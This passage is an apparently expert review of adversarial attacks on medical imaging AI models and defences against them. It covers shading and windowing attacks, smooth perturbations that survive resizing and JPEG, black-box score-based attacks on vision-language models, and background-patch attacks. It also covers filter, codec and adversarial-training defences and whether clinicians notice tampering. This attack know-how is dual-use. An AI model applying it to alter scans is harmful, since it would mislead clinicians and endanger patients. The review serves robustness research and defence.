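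The models that worked before the attack provide better evidence. Rad-CLIP classified 85.5% of X-rays correctly before the attack and 28.0% after it, and BioMed-CLIP went from 81.5% to 44.0% on MRI. BMC-CLIP held up better on MRI, losing 21.5 percentage points. These are all zero-shot results, but a hospital product is normally trained for its specific task, so we can't tell from CoDA's figures how such a product would do.

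### Which stage does the damage

In a separate experiment under the looser limit, Chen and colleagues tested each stage of the attack alone. Averaged over the twelve tests, shading lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, delivery by 11.9 and remapping by 21.0. Remapping was the most harmful stage in eleven tests and tied with delivery in the twelfth. Remapping alone produced about two thirds of the full attack's effect. An attacker could therefore achieve most of that effect by altering only brightness and contrast, which hospital software has to set for every CT slice.

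Chen and colleagues conclude that the stages amplify one another, but their comparison doesn't establish this. The figures for the full attack come from the main results, where the search tries seven combinations on each image, including the three single stages, and keeps the worst. A search with more options will nearly always find something worse, even if the stages never interact. A fairer test would compare the worst of the three single stages for each image with the worst of all seven combinations.

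BMC-CLIP scored higher on CT after the attacks, rising from 54.0% on unaltered images to 63.0% after the shading attack and 58.0% after the delivery attack. This is odd because the attacks search for changes that cause errors. The scores may have risen because CoDA applies each change as strongly as the SSIM limit allows, which can rule out leaving the image nearly as it was. But such a result would also be expected from a model that is close to guessing.

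### Worst-case settings compared with bad luck

Every operation in CoDA also happens by accident, so it matters how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of unoptimised artifacts. They took 200 brain MRI scans, 200 chest X-rays and 200 retinal optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, half of them normal, and added shading, noise, motion, cropping or rotation. Their "weak" artifacts partly obscured the image but left it interpretable. They tested mostly 2024 models: GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, BioMed-CLIP and MedGemma.

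Average accuracy on unaltered images was only 60% to 65%. Weak artifacts reduced it by 3.3% of its value on MRI, 9.1% on OCT and 10.5% on X-rays, far less than CoDA did. But cropping raised one Claude version's accuracy on MRI by 13.3%, probably because it removed empty background. Shading raised GPT-4o's by 8.9%. Cheng and colleagues had counted refusals as errors, and they suspect accuracy rose because the model refused fewer questions.

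Chen and colleagues organised their MRI and X-ray images in the same way, so BioMed-CLIP's results allow a rough comparison between the two studies. On MRI, its accuracy was 77.0% without artifacts and 80.1% with weak noise, while CoDA reduced it from 81.5% to 44.0%, so almost all the harm came from the attacker's choice. On X-rays, weak noise alone reduced its accuracy from 76.0% to 46.6%, close to the 45.5% it scored under CoDA with the stricter limit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that artifacts which make the lungs look more opaque push models towards a diagnosis of disease. The noise was visible and had no SSIM limit, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that random changes of a few grey levels usually have little effect.

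Attacks can also lower accuracy further than accidental artifacts can. Noise affects scans in the same way whatever the diagnosis, so on a balanced set accuracy normally falls no lower than chance, or 50%. CoDA uses the correct diagnosis to choose the settings for each image, so it can push accuracy far below that. Under the looser limit, BioMed-CLIP classified 24.5% of X-rays correctly. A hospital that found such a figure in an audit would have reason to suspect an attack, not just a badly calibrated scanner.

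The "strong" artifacts in the same study made images unreadable, so a good model should have refused to give a diagnosis. The models flagged poor quality in only 19.4% of the MRI scans, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. These rates varied a lot with the artifact and the answer format. The earlier Claude version flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none with strong rotation. The newer version flagged 62.9% of the noisy MRI scans when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when it had to choose a fixed category. Software that accepts only "normal" or "diseased" from a model may therefore lose its only warning that an image is unreadable.

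A second benchmark, MediMeta-C, is larger but harder to interpret. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) applies seven types of corruption, including noise, blur, brightness changes and pixelation, at five strengths to five datasets. It reports that existing medical models degrade severely, but BioMed-CLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays was 37.5% before corruption and 38.0% after, on a task with three possible answers. Two other models also scored exactly 37.5% on the clean images, which suggests all three gave nearly every image the same label.

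The main score in MediMeta-C doesn't show how far a model's accuracy falls from its own starting point, because it divides the model's errors by those of the original CLIP on the same corrupted images. Imam and colleagues fine-tuned the one model that was accurate enough to show a large drop, using a tenth of the clean training images. It identified 80.1% of blood cells correctly without corruption and 42.7% with it, averaged over all types and strengths of corruption. On mammograms, its accuracy went from 60.7% to 60.6%. So ordinary corruption can nearly halve a working model's accuracy or leave it almost unchanged, depending on the task.

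### Earlier attacks through shading and scanner settings

CoDA combined ideas that had been around since 2020. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, built an attack that used only shading. A bias field is a gradual change in brightness across an image, common in MRI and X-rays, and it multiplies the pixel values instead of adding to them. The attack used a smooth field chosen to make a network confuse pneumonia with normal lungs. The three target networks correctly classified about 88% of unaltered X-rays.

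With white-box access, the shading fooled the networks on 34% to 39% of the images, while most ordinary noise attacks with a budget of about 25 grey levels succeeded every time. The smoothness requirement clearly made the attack much less effective. However, shading transferred better between networks. Shading that Tian and colleagues built on one network fooled the other two on 6% to 20% of images, compared with at most 2.5% for noise. That advantage may depend on the set-up, because Finlayson and colleagues had found that noise transfers very well between networks of the same design.

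Tian and colleagues judged realism with BRISQUE, a program that rates image quality without needing the original. On one network, the shaded images scored 28.6, and the images from most noise attacks scored between 28.7 and 30.1, where lower is better. The team describes obvious noise in the noise-attacked images, so a difference this small is weak evidence of what a radiologist would accept.

In *Adversarial attacks on deep learning models for fatty liver disease classification*, published the same year, Byra, Styczynski and colleagues (2020) attacked the step in which an ultrasound scanner turns echoes into an image. The scanner amplifies echoes from deep tissue to make up for signal lost on the way, then compresses a wide range of echo strengths into 256 grey levels. Using raw echoes from 33 patients, the researchers made small changes to three settings, the correction for lost signal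 and two cut-offs for echo strength, guided only by the network's output. The network had diagnosed 27 of the patients correctly, and the attack reversed 13 of those diagnoses, or 48%. In one successful case, the correction went from 0.90 to 1.05, and the cut-offs moved by 1.5 and 0.5 decibels.

Sonographers routinely adjust such settings to get a picture they like, and Byra and colleagues note that similar changes can happen by accident. But the network's training data was unusually narrow. All of its training images from that scanner used the same reconstruction settings, and the 33 patients appear to have been part of the training data. Training on differently reconstructed images would probably have made the network more robust, as the researchers say. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) continues this line of work with two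 black-box attacks designed around the properties of ultrasound and aimed at a model that outlines thyroid nodules.

### Smooth patterns within a pixel budget

The other approach keeps the usual limit on pixel changes in adversarial attacks but restricts the pattern to low frequencies, meaning slow variations across the image. The resulting perturbation looks like faint clouds or gradients instead of the typical fine static, and these have many innocent causes in medical images. In MRI, tissue close to the receiver coil appears brighter. X-ray beams are not perfectly even. JPEG files usually store colour at half the resolution of brightness, so soft-edged colour errors are normal in photographs of skin or pathology slides.

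Smooth patterns also survive resizing, which most images go through on their way to a model. Suppose the software halves an image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels. A wave that repeats every λ pixels keeps its shape, but its strength is multiplied by

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{\lambda}\right)$$

A wave that repeats every 64 pixels keeps 99.9% of its strength. One that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 71%, and one that alternates from pixel to pixel disappears. An attacker who knows exactly how the software resizes can allow for this, but a smooth pattern doesn't require that knowledge. JPEG compression also preserves smooth patterns better, because it rounds them in the finest steps.

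Restricting the perturbation to smooth patterns weakens the attack in the white-box results for shading, but it makes a black-box search easier because a smooth pattern has far fewer parameters to search.

*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (ICML 2026) tests this approach on three vision-language models: Google's MedGemma with 4 and 27 billion parameters, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL with 4 billion. These models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every candidate token at each step. The attacker could submit images and see these scores, but had no access to the weights. Some developer interfaces return such scores, but ordinary chat windows don't. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the scores directly.

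The questions came from MedXpertQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and the images included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. Under a fixed limit on pixel changes, the attack changed more than 40% of the previously correct answers. The paper describes the altered images as clinically plausible and similar to the results of harmless preprocessing or encoding, and argues that this makes them harder to detect from input logs than text attacks.

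A multiple-choice test probably makes the attack look more effective than it is. The model has to pick one of a few letters, and on hard questions some of its answers will be correct only by luck or by a small margin, so a small change in the scores is enough to switch the answer. Changing a diagnosis in a written report requires altering a longer sequence of tokens, so the 40% is not an estimate of the share of reports an attacker could falsify. The figure also doesn't apply to a service that returns only text, where an attacker would get much less information from each query.

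Attacks that could change colour worked consistently better than those limited to brightness, which the paper attributes to the greater freedom that colour allows. The linear model of the previous section gives an idea of the difference. A brightness change has to move a pixel's red, green and blue values together, even though the best direction may differ between channels. If the model's weights for the three channels are independent and follow a bell curve, an attacker with free choice of colour can shift the score √3, or about 1.7, times as far with the same budget. This puts colour images such as skin photographs and pathology slides more at risk than X-rays. There is also no ordinary reason for an X-ray to have a coloured tint, and software could find one by checking whether the three channels are equal.

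Attackers may also not know what question a clinician will ask about the image. Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *SPARTA*, designed perturbations that keep working when the question changes. Their method adjusts the wave patterns that make up the image instead of its individual pixels, and trains the perturbation against varying text. On three medical models and four sets of questions, it succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for an existing attack. The gain is modest, and the older attack's success rate may be more worrying, since it means that attack already carried over to many questions.

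### Patterns in the background

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents a different way to hide the change. Its attack, MedFocusLeak, finds the region that matters for the diagnosis and alters only background patches outside it, to draw the model's attention away from the disease so that it writes a wrong but believable finding. The researchers built the perturbations on four public CLIP models and relied on transfer to the target, so the attacker needs neither the target's weights nor its scores. The perturbation budget was 16 grey levels out of 255, much larger than in the white-box attacks on single-purpose classifiers.

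The evaluation used 1,000 images of several types and six models. For each question, a GPT-4 model compared the report on the altered image with the report on the original and scored from 0 to 1 how misleading the diagnosis had become. It lowered the score if the report got the type of scan wrong, because a clinician would notice that error at once.

| Model | MedFocusLeak | Best of five earlier attacks |
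|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| QwenVL-7B | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.48 is one AI model's rating of how much two texts differ, not the share of diagnoses that were wrong. Some difference would probably appear without any attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score was 0.33 with a budget of 4 grey levels, 0.34 with 8, and 0.48 with 16. If the attack caused all of the difference, the score should have risen more clearly when the budget doubled from 4 to 8. Random background changes of the same size would make a useful control. The GPT-5 figure needs extra caution because the paper labels the GPT-5 column "predicted" in its separate ultrasound results, so some of the numbers behind the average may not be measurements.

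Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models which reason before answering resist the attack better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1 scored lower than the open general-purpose models. This is possible, but the models differ in many other ways. The open models may have scored higher because their image encoders are more like the CLIP models the researchers used to build the attack.

The paper's own test with human viewers doesn't support its description of the perturbations as imperceptible. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 altered images of each type for how well they preserved the original. On their scale, 5 meant indistinguishable from the original, and 3 meant noticeable changes in an image that was still readable. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.5, and the two earlier attacks in the comparison averaged 3.1 and 1.5. The interns compared the images with the originals,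 which a clinician normally couldn't do, so the changes might be less noticeable in practice.

Background changes also imitate artifacts poorly in some images. In a CT slice with a soft-tissue window, the air around the patient is uniformly black, and apart from JPEG ripples close to the skin, few ordinary causes could put texture there. In pathology slides, tissue often fills the frame and leaves the attacker few places to hide a pattern. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a limitation.

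The newest models in their tests are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer ones since. An attack that relies on transfer may become weaker or stronger when a company replaces its image encoder, so the scores can't be applied to the newer models without retesting.

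## Whether compression, smoothing or retraining removes a perturbation

A hospital could try to make alterations harmless instead of trying to recognise altered images. It could filter every image before the model receives it, or retrain the model so that small changes matter less. Filters have often done well in tests where the attacker didn't know about them, and badly where the attacker did. Retraining holds up better, but it usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered images.

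### Why JPEG looked like a defence

Early attacks usually chose a change for each pixel separately, which made much of the perturbation fine-grained. JPEG compression rounds the finest detail most coarsely, so it should damage such a perturbation more than it damages the anatomy. *I2V-DETACH* (2026), a paper on making videos from other people's photographs without permission, gives this as the reason JPEG weakens perturbations. Compression also takes little computing time and works with any model. When Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) added JPEG to an image classifier in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, the time per image rose only from 5 to 8 milliseconds.

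Dziugaite and colleagues showed that JPEG compression could undo attacks even at quality 75. Shin and Song then bypassed this defence by including an approximation of JPEG in the gradient calculation, which produced perturbations that survive compression.

Räber and colleagues measured how much it matters whether the attacker allows for compression, using photographs from ten easy classes and perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. Without a defence, the attack reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy to 4%. JPEG compression at quality 25 raised it to 98% if the attacker ignored the compression, but only to 21% if the attacker allowed for it. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the corresponding accuracies were 56% and 4%.

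### Why the order matters

A filter can only remove changes that are already in the image. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that compressing an image before an attack helps the attacker. Their argument uses the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The model classifies the image correctly as long as the margin is above zero.

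If an image has a margin of 5 and an attack can lower it by 4 (the numbers are invented), the model still answers correctly. Compressing the image first removes some of the detail the model relied on, which might lower the margin to 3. The same attack then lowers it to −1, and the model answers incorrectly.

Now suppose a stronger attack lowers the margin by 7, from 5 to −2, before the image is compressed. Compression still lowers the margin by 2, but it also damages the perturbation. If that damage reverses 5 points of the attack's 7-point reduction, the margin ends at 1 and the answer is right again.

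The argument also has a mathematical form. Let m(C(x)) be the margin of the compressed image and L the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the image. The smallest perturbation that can change the answer, r, then satisfies

$$r \ge \frac{m(C(x))}{L}$$

Evans and colleagues reverse this inequality into an upper limit on r, but their reasoning supports only the lower limit. A smaller margin therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that attacks get easier, so that claim has to rest on experiments. In one experiment, they sampled small changes around 100 correctly classified images and found that the average margin shrank as JPEG compression got stronger.

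One comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and a ResNet-18 network that classifies 79.3% of them correctly. A single-step attack reduced accuracy to 23.4%, and compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.9%. When compression came before the attack, accuracy fell to 8.5%.

The paper presents 23.4% and 8.5% as results for the same budget, but they don't match. Both of its tables that include the 8.5% pair it with 10.0% for uncompressed images, though one lists the pair at a budget of 0.03 and the other at 0.06. The second table gives accuracy in percent at four budgets:

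| Budget (grey levels) | Attack on uncompressed images | Attack on compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (5) | 42.1 | 38.2 |
| 0.04 (10) | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| 0.06 (15) | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.08 (20) | 4.5 | 3.8 |

At equal budgets, prior compression lowers the model's accuracy by another 1 to 4 percentage points, not 15. Compression would probably have caused some of that loss without any attack. The effect looks larger on larger photographs, but the paper's default settings give the single-step attack twice as large a budget on compressed images as on uncompressed ones. Under a stronger attack that repeats small steps, the main CIFAR-100 results show both ResNet networks doing better on compressed images. ResNet-18 kept 4.7% accuracy on compressed images and 0.01% on uncompressed ones.

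Better evidence comes from six networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. When perturbations were limited to a stated 8 grey levels, compressing the images beforehand lowered the networks' accuracy under attack by a further 4.5 to 8.8 percentage points. Compression probably does amplify attacks, but only modestly, and all of these tests used everyday photographs.

For a hospital, the order of the steps matters more than the exact size of the effect. Storing an image as a JPEG does not protect it from someone who alters it between the archive and the model. The filter would have to be the last step before the model to act on such a change.

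### What filters did to attacked X-rays

Gabriel and Yusuf tried two simple defences on 150 attacked images in their audit of a chest X-ray classifier. One was Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The other was voting, in which the model classifies five slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each image and the majority label becomes the result.

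| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 89.3 |
| Attack, no defence | 61.3 |
| Attack, then smoothing | 34.7 |
| Attack, then voting | 72.7 |

Guessing among three possible answers would give 33.3% accuracy, so the model performed close to chance after smoothing. Gabriel and Yusuf conclude that smoothing destroyed the fine texture the model needs while leaving the attack intact. That may be right, but they report no accuracy for smoothed X-rays without an attack. If the model also fails on those, the experiment shows that it can't classify blurred images and reveals little about the perturbation.

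A fall to chance is also surprisingly large for such a mild blur, with a width (σ) of one pixel. One possible cause is a coding error. The blur function acts along every dimension of its input by default, so if it received all the X-rays as a single block, it would have mixed each one with its neighbours in the block. Voting did recover some accuracy, perhaps because a perturbation fitted to exact pixel positions becomes less effective when the image shifts. The paper says that a third defence, a few steps of retraining on attacked images, also failed, but gives no figure.

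A little arithmetic shows what smoothing can and can't remove. Gaussian smoothing multiplies the strength of a wave that repeats every λ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

With σ = 1, a wave that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 29% of its strength, while one that repeats every 64 pixels keeps 99.5%. The smooth, cloud-like perturbations described in the previous section would therefore remain almost unchanged. A change of window like those in CoDA would too, because it alters the brightness of whole regions.

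Reducing the 64-pixel wave to a tenth of its strength would take a blur of about 22 pixels. Many models receive a chest X-ray shrunk to 224 pixels across, which makes a 1 cm lung nodule about six pixels wide. A 22-pixel blur would leave that nodule with about 1% of its contrast. Even the one-pixel blur removes about 60% of the contrast of a line one pixel wide, and the edge of a collapsed lung can be that thin. A filter could instead remove slow variations and keep the fine detail, but it would also remove the faint haze that fluid and early pneumonia often produce.

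Attackers can also redraw the image with a generative model. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw chest X-rays, and used the classifier's gradients, which require white-box access, to steer the output towards images it would misclassify. They set no pixel budget, but the redrawn images had an average SSIM of 0.91 with the originals. The change is part of the redrawn ribs and lung texture, so there is no separate layer of noise for a filter to remove.

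Defences were tested on a network that checks X-rays for several diseases at once. The table gives the network's AUC for telling X-rays with a disease from those without it, which was 0.799 on unaltered images.

| Defence | Redrawn images | Single-step pixel attack | Repeated-step pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.523 | 0.496 |
| Smoothing | 0.458 | 0.536 | 0.512 |
| JPEG | 0.465 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
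| Retraining, 50% attacked images | 0.494 | 0.568 | 0.577 |
| Retraining, 75% attacked images | 0.536 | 0.581 | 0.599 |

Neither filter raised the AUC by more than 0.04 for any attack. Pal and colleagues see this as a particular problem for generated images, but the filters helped about as little against pixel attacks, which should have been easier to remove. The pixel attacks may have been too strong for a mild filter, since the single-step noise was plainly visible (average SSIM 0.52).

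The study also has no result for X-rays that the generator redrew without an attack. Redrawing alone can lose fine detail and lower the AUC, but it shouldn't normally push the AUC below 0.5, so the value of 0.444 suggests that the steering had an effect. Retraining helped most, but the resulting AUC of 0.536 is only slightly better than chance.

### Compression that learns what to keep

A codec (a program that compresses and restores images) that chooses better than JPEG what to discard might remove the perturbation. Neural codecs learn from examples which details people notice, and rebuild the rest when they restore the image. In their first paper, Räber and colleagues found that two neural codecs, HiFiC and ELIC, usually beat JPEG as a defence. Against an attacker who took the defence into account and had a budget of 4 grey levels, ResNet-50's accuracy was 54% with ELIC, 38% with HiFiC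 and 28% with JPEG. They also reported that compressing and restoring an image several times made the defence much stronger.

Later that year, the same four researchers tested these claims with stronger attacks in *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) and withdrew some of the claims. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which ResNet-50 classifies with about 80% accuracy. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent when various codecs process the images before classification and the attack budget is 8 grey levels.

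| Codec | No attack | Attacker ignores the codec | Most effective attack on the codec and model together |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 60.8 | 0.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 57.6 | 5.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 6.7 |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 57.4 | 21.1 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 21.2 |

Judged by the middle column alone, five of the six codecs look like good defences. Even attacking the codec and model together can give misleading results, as it did with Hyperprior. When Räber and colleagues computed gradients directly through Hyperprior, accuracy stayed at 78.7%, as if the defence were perfect, because the gradients helped the attack no more than random numbers did. When the team trained a second network to imitate the codec and took gradients from that instead, the attack succeeded almost every time. Researchers use the term gradient masking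 for a defence that hides the direction of the attack without removing the weakness.

Most of the apparent strength of repeated compression came from the same effect. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy under attack was 67.9% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when the attacker computed them through a single round.

The MRIC and CRDR codecs resisted attacks best at their high-realism settings, which fill in lost texture with plausible invented detail. Räber and colleagues think this helps because the restored image looks like the ones the classifier trained on and the invented detail covers the perturbation. But on a subset of 5,000 images, lengthening the attack from 10 steps to 400 cut accuracy with CRDR from 24.4% to 6.5%.

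Inventing leaves in a photograph is harmless, but a codec that invents detail in a scan could add a nodule or replace a real one with normal tissue. A hospital that used such a codec would accept the risk Qurashi describes for AI reconstruction to gain a partial defence that researchers have tested only on photographs. Showing the radiologist the original and giving the model the restored copy would limit the danger, although the model could still report something that isn't there.

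### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, give the usual formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right) \right]$$

Here f is the model, θ its weights, and ℓ the loss for an image x with the correct label y. For each image, training searches within the budget ε for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. It finds new perturbations as the weights change, so the model can't just memorise an old set. The search is approximate because finding the worst δ exactly takes too long, but it still makes training several times slower.

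Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested a version of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack. They used five sets of medical images, including pathology slides, X-rays and ultrasound. Under strong attacks limited to changes of 4 grey levels, normally trained networks were right at most 0.04% of the time, while adversarially trained networks were right 57% to 74% of the time.

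This protection lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On pathology slides, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, a loss that many hospitals would find hard to accept to guard against a rare event.

Another experiment in the paper helps explain this tradeoff. Mouton and colleagues altered each training image so that a network mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labeled the image with that wrong class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and the labels made no sense. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 59% of unaltered pathology slides correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, and reached 82% on pneumonia, compared with 50% for guessing. The faint patterns that attacks exploit evidently carry information about the diagnosis. A model that learns to ignore them loses that information, and a filter that removes them may lose it too.

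Those patterns are also fragile in ordinary use. When blur, noise, contrast changes or JPEG compression were added to retinal scans, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 60.9%. It helped on four of the five datasets, but not on the pneumonia dataset. A hospital with varied scanners might therefore want adversarial training even if it isn't worried about attacks. However, the images were only 32 × 32 pixels, too small to show much of the detail radiologists rely on, so the benefit and the drawback may not carry over to full-size scans.

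Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by combining adversarial training with artificially varied images and rewarding the model for giving the same answer to the original, varied and attacked versions of each image. They report that models trained this way resisted attacks on mammograms, X-rays and lung ultrasound better than models trained with six other methods, and were also highly accurate on ordinary images.

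Their test used weak perturbations, at least for mammograms. The budget of 0.15 appears to limit the total (Euclidean) size of the change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread over an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, that is about 0.04 grey levels per pixel, too little for an ordinary image file to store. The ultrasound set has 3,119 frames from only 195 videos. If the researchers split it by frame, near-identical images ended up in both the training and test data, and the accuracy figures are too high.

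Adversarial training may also protect a model only against the kind of change it was trained on. A network trained to resist shifts of 4 grey levels was not trained on a new window setting that changes pixel values by dozens of levels. Mouton and colleagues' results suggest that some resistance carries over to ordinary contrast changes, but an attacker would pick the most damaging one. Combining defences doesn't necessarily help. When Räber and colleagues put the CRDR codec in front of eleven adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack at 8 grey levels fell by 5 to 8 points in every case, possibly because the codec removed details that those networks had learned to use.

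### Repairing a model without full retraining

Retraining a large vision-language model takes labelled images and computing power that a hospital may not have. Chen and colleagues tried a much smaller fix, called token-space repair, on two of the models they had attacked with CoDA. They left the image encoder unchanged and added one adjustable layer, an adapter, after it. The adapter corrects the encoder's vector for each image patch, or token, before the model compares the image with text.

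The adapter trained only on unaltered images and mildly varied copies of them. One part of its training loss rewarded correct diagnoses, and another rewarded giving two varied copies of an image the same score. An optional third part pushed the repaired model to match a second model, the teacher, in how similar the patches of an image were to one another.

The repair improved accuracy on attacked MRI scans, X-rays and CT slices, and using the teacher improved it further. Chen and colleagues show these results only in a chart, and they say accuracy was still clearly lower than on unaltered images, especially for X-ray and CT.

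The teachers were chosen for accuracy under attack, but some were otherwise poor models, which may have limited the gains. The X-ray teacher, UniMed-CLIP, was much less accurate on unaltered images than its student, Rad-CLIP. The CT results are also hard to interpret. In a few settings, the repaired model did better on attacked images than the original had on clean ones, but the original had been close to guessing. Training such a model on the task could raise its score without making it more resistant to attack.

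A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues tested the repair on stored images from the earlier attack, whose settings CoDA had chosen to fool the original model. The adapter changes which settings are most harmful, so the old images may not fool the repaired model even if new ones would. JPEG compression looked like a good defence for the same reason when the attacker didn't account for it. An attacker who can see the repaired model's scores could run the search again on that model.

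## What clinicians can and cannot notice

A clinician who works with an AI model could catch an attack by noticing either that someone altered the image or that the model's answer is wrong. A radiologist may see nothing odd in an altered X-ray and still reject the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia because the lungs look clear. Another may recognise that a scan is a forgery without knowing what the original showed. Most published tests measure only one of these abilities, but some papers use the results to draw conclusions about the other.

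### Detail that networks use and radiologists ignore

A change can alter a network's answer and mean nothing to a radiologist if the two rely on different parts of the image. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, looked for such a gap by blurring mammograms. Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams and decided for each breast whether it contained a malignant lesion. Neural networks read the same exams. There were nine levels of blur, including none, and each level is named by a length w on the breast, from 0.17 to 4 mm. A pattern that repeats every λ millimetres keeps this share of its strength:

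$$e^{-w^2/2\lambda^2}$$

At the strongest setting, a pattern that repeats every 4 mm keeps 61% of its strength, one that repeats every 2 mm keeps 14%, and one that repeats every 1 mm or less disappears.

Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random level of blur, because someone who had already read a sharp version would remember it. That left most combinations of reader, exam and blur empty, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to fill them in:

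$$P(\text{malignant}) = \sigma\left(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\right)$$

Here σ converts any number into a probability, b is the general tendency for lesion type g, μ is the effect of the individual case n, and ν is the effect of reader r's habits. The last term, γ, is the effect of blur level s on lesions of type g.

The effect of blur depended on the type of lesion. Blur made both the radiologists and the networks worse at finding malignant microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it made the networks less confident and less accurate but had almost no effect on the radiologists. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types, people and networks seemed equally sensitive to blur.

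They also asked seven radiologists to mark up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams, then blurred the inside of those regions, the outside, or the whole image. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the fine detail that affected the networks was therefore outside the regions the radiologists marked.

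The paper concludes that the networks rely on fine detail that radiologists ignore. But in another of its experiments, networks trained on blurred mammograms separated malignant soft tissue lesions from other cases about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp ones. So the fine detail was not necessary for this task, and the original networks may have failed partly because they had not been trained on blurred images. The correct explanation makes little difference to an attacker, since either way the network reacts to something the radiologist disregards.

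The human results are less certain than the machine results because the exams contained only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, which gave about 33 readings per level of blur across all ten radiologists. A modest effect on the radiologists could easily have gone unnoticed.

A radiologist reviewing AI results can't reliably detect tampering by checking only the region around a suspected lesion, because the change that misled the network may be somewhere else. MedFocusLeak, the background attack described earlier, exploits this. But the blur experiment doesn't show that radiologists fail to see such changes. Nobody asked them whether the images looked blurred, and earlier research had found that radiologists can see motion blur from about 0.4 mm, so the stronger settings were probably obvious. Blur also only removes detail and isn't aimed at any model, whereas an attacker adds a pattern chosen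 for its effect on one model.

### Small changes in heart tracings and tissue slides

Few studies have tested whether clinicians notice small adversarial perturbations. The most informative ones used electrocardiograms (ECGs) and pathology slides, not radiology images. No published study has tested radiologists on CoDA, the attack that most closely imitates a hospital's own image processing.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that sorts short heart tracings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. Ordinary attack methods left small square steps in the tracing that no heart produces, so they smoothed the perturbation by averaging neighbouring points in time. In a white-box attack, the smoothed perturbation changed the network's answer on 74% of the tracings it had classified correctly.

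Two specialists then looked at pairs consisting of an original tracing and its altered version, and said which was which. They were right for 95% of the pairs made with the ordinary method and 62% of the smoothed ones. Guessing gives 50%. If a reader truly sees the difference in a share s of the pairs and guesses in the rest, then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.62$$

and s is 24%. By the same reasoning, the readers saw the difference in 90% of the ordinary pairs. Smoothing clearly helped the attacker, but Han and colleagues go too far when they call the altered tracings indistinguishable from the originals. On the other hand, their readers had the original beside the altered tracing and knew that one of the two was fake. Neither is true in a clinic.

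In a second ECG study, *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019), three cardiologists diagnosed a mixed set of 48 tracings, made up of 12 originals and 36 altered versions of them. They gave every altered tracing the same diagnosis as its original. The paper concludes that the attack aroused no suspicion, but the cardiologists' task was to name the rhythm, not to look for tampering. The paper also reports that they thought the small disturbances might be instrument noise. It suggests that the diagnoses held up because cardiologists judge rhythm largely from the spacing of the tall peaks, and most of the perturbation fell in the valleys between them.

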